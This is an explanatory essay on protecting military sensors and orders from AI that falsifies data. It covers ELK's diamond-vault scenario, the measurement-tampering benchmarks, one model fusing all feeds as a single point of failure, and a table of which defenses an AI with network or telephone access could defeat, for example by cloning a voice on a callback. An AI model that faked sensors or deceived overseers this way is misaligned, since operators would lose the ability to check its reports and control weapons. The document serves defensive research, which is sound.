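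In early December Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. One describes a quantum algorithm that is faster in theory than earlier ones, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is far slower than existing methods. Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest methods available, but says in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) that the result lowers its long-term confidence in the type of lattice the standard uses. The other three papers raised its confidence in a different type.

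The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old ones. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography depends on. His argument is strong for websites, whose owners can change a method with a software update, but weaker for locks inside weapons. If a military has kept those locks off the network, it has to send someone to update each one, so the safest hardware may get the new code last.

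The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A forger can do little with an old signature if every order has its own number and expiry time. An old message that contains a code word or key is more dangerous, which is another reason never to send code words or keys over the network.

A force can also apply source diversity to its codes by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that the adversary has to break both. For the few orders that can release a weapon, a printed one-time code is safer still, because its security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem that an AI might solve.

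### Would more cameras help?

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have examined a harder version of the sensor problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras would show after each possible plan, and a planner chooses the plan whose pictures look best to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a false picture in front of the camera.

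The short introduction *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the AI may in some sense "know" that the camera is compromised, since it needed that information to predict the picture. People looking at the picture see only a diamond. The problem is how to train the AI to report that information when it doesn't appear on any screen.

Adding cameras may not expose an AI's tampering. Each new camera adds a view that the AI has to fake, but a system able to fake what all the old cameras show may be able to fake the new view too. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an extreme case in which an AI secretly builds tiny machines that take a room's contents apart and replace them with imitations. If someone broke an egg to test whether it was real, the machines could reproduce the sound. The paper concludes that for some kinds of tampering, no possible sensor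 would reveal what had happened.

This argument rests on finding any conceivable case in which a proposal fails, so it doesn't show that such tampering is likely or within an adversary's means. It also assumes an AI that can rearrange the physical world. An adversary confined to a network can't replace the truck on the road, so a single patrol can still expose the deception.

The argument applies more directly when the AI under review also controls the sensors. Suppose one system flies a fleet of drones, chooses their routes and reports on its own strikes. Adding ten cameras to those drones would produce more images, but the system would control those too. The operator needs a source that the system does not run and has not learned to predict.

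*Some hacky ELK ideas* proposes a similar defense, in which people hold back whole kinds of sensor data and use them only as a cross-check. This works best when faking the held-back data takes a different sort of work from faking the rest. For example, if an AI has learned to make camera footage look right, people could record a ground vibration sensor's readings on paper and keep them out of its training. But each time the AI learns the result of a comparison, it may learn something about the hidden source. An AI that could replace everything in the room would also defeat this check.

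### Can a model's own knowledge reveal tampering?

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies part of this problem experimentally. It defines measurement tampering as an AI manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short program with a "vault" that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. Some programs remove the diamond and alter what the measurements return.

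The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to tell from its internal calculations whether the diamond was really there. They gave their methods a set of simple, untampered examples and a larger set in which some measurements were false, but did not reveal which. They scored each method by how often it rated a real success above a faked one, so guessing would score 50%.

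One of the better detection methods learned from examples in which the measurements disagreed. A disagreement often means that someone tried to tamper and only partly succeeded, and the traces can help identify attempts that succeeded completely. By the same principle, a feed that briefly contradicted the others last month deserves an investigation even if all the feeds agree today, because the contradiction may have come from an earlier tampering attempt that failed.

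On the vault programs, four of the new methods beat the simplest ones, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On a second dataset, made up of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, the best method beat the simple ones but was still far from perfect. The simple methods did better than the new ones at telling whether a computer program was correct. The researchers created the false measurements themselves and did not train an AI to tamper, so the tests included no adversary that adapted to the detector.

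Later work has come closer to an operator's situation. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) used radiation detectors of the kind inspectors need for nuclear arms control, where the other side may have had access to the equipment. Fuzz testing gives a device many random or unusual inputs, and the differential version compares its responses with those of an untampered device. The method detected representative tampering attempts, especially in the stream of gamma-ray data. This is encouraging for equipment checks before an operation, but someone who knew the test might design the tampering to pass it. The Melbourne study did include an adversary who optimized its forgeries against the detector, and the detector gave less protection as more sensors were compromised.

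### What if the defender uses AI too?

The signatories of an August 2026 open letter expected AI attacks to become more numerous and more complicated, but said that AI is also giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. An AI could compare thousands of feeds, trace each one to its instrument and detect when two supposedly separate sources share a database. Targeting cells now have too few staff to do this by hand.

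The NCSC is more cautious. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. The imbalance may be worse with falsified data, because a defender has time to test a software repair, but an operator has to trust the AI's judgment of live data in real time.

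The greatest danger is that one model reads all the sources. Suppose an adversary has an independent 1 in 10 chance of falsifying each of four sources. It falsifies all four in 1 attempt out of 10,000. If one model reads them and gives the operator a single verdict, and the adversary can mislead that model in 1 attempt out of 100, the operator receives a false verdict about 101 times in 10,000. The model has become a common cause of failure, so false verdicts occur about a hundred times as often even though the sensors are as separate as before. Software that fuses warning data carries the same risk.

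Using several models helps less than it seems. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots, as the 27 separately written student programs did. An adversary can also practice on a copy of any publicly available model.

A sensible rule is that the model can prompt extra checks but never replace required ones. If it finds a contradiction, someone investigates, but the operator makes every required check even if it finds none. An adversary who controls the model can then cause delay but can't use it to remove a safeguard. The force should also keep at least one source away from the model, such as a radar screen that the crew read directly or a patrol's spoken report. It can also connect the sensors to the model through a one-way link, a device that lets data pass only from the sensors to the model, so that the model can't change them.

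### The four defenses at each access level

The entries below assume a capable AI that has not corrupted anyone or tampered with equipment before delivery. If it has, any of these measures may fail.

| Defense | Level 1: one data feed | Level 2: the whole network | Level 3: the network and telephones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically separate sensors | Usually hold, because the other feeds contradict the false one | Fail on the operator's screen, because the AI can make every feed agree. Hold if the operator can get a reading that bypasses the network | Hold only if the operator can read a sensor directly, because the AI can also alter what a distant crew reports by telephone |
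| Confirmation by voice or in person | Holds for orders, because a callback reaches the real commander, who may still have seen the same false data | Holds for orders if the telephones don't use the network. The commander has probably seen the same false data | A call fails, because the AI can answer it in a cloned voice. A meeting or a printed one-time code tied to the order still holds |
| Release hardware kept off the network | Holds against release without consent, because no message can close the switch. Doesn't help an operator whom the false feed has deceived | Holds against release without consent for the same reason, but the AI can now give the operator a consistent false picture | Holds against release without consent, because the switch doesn't use the telephone. The operator has fewer ways to discover the deception before closing it |
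| Independent observers | Hold, because they see the place itself and can report by another route | Hold if their reports bypass the network. Otherwise the AI can change or block them | Hold if they report in person. A printed one-time code exposes a changed report, but the AI can still block it |
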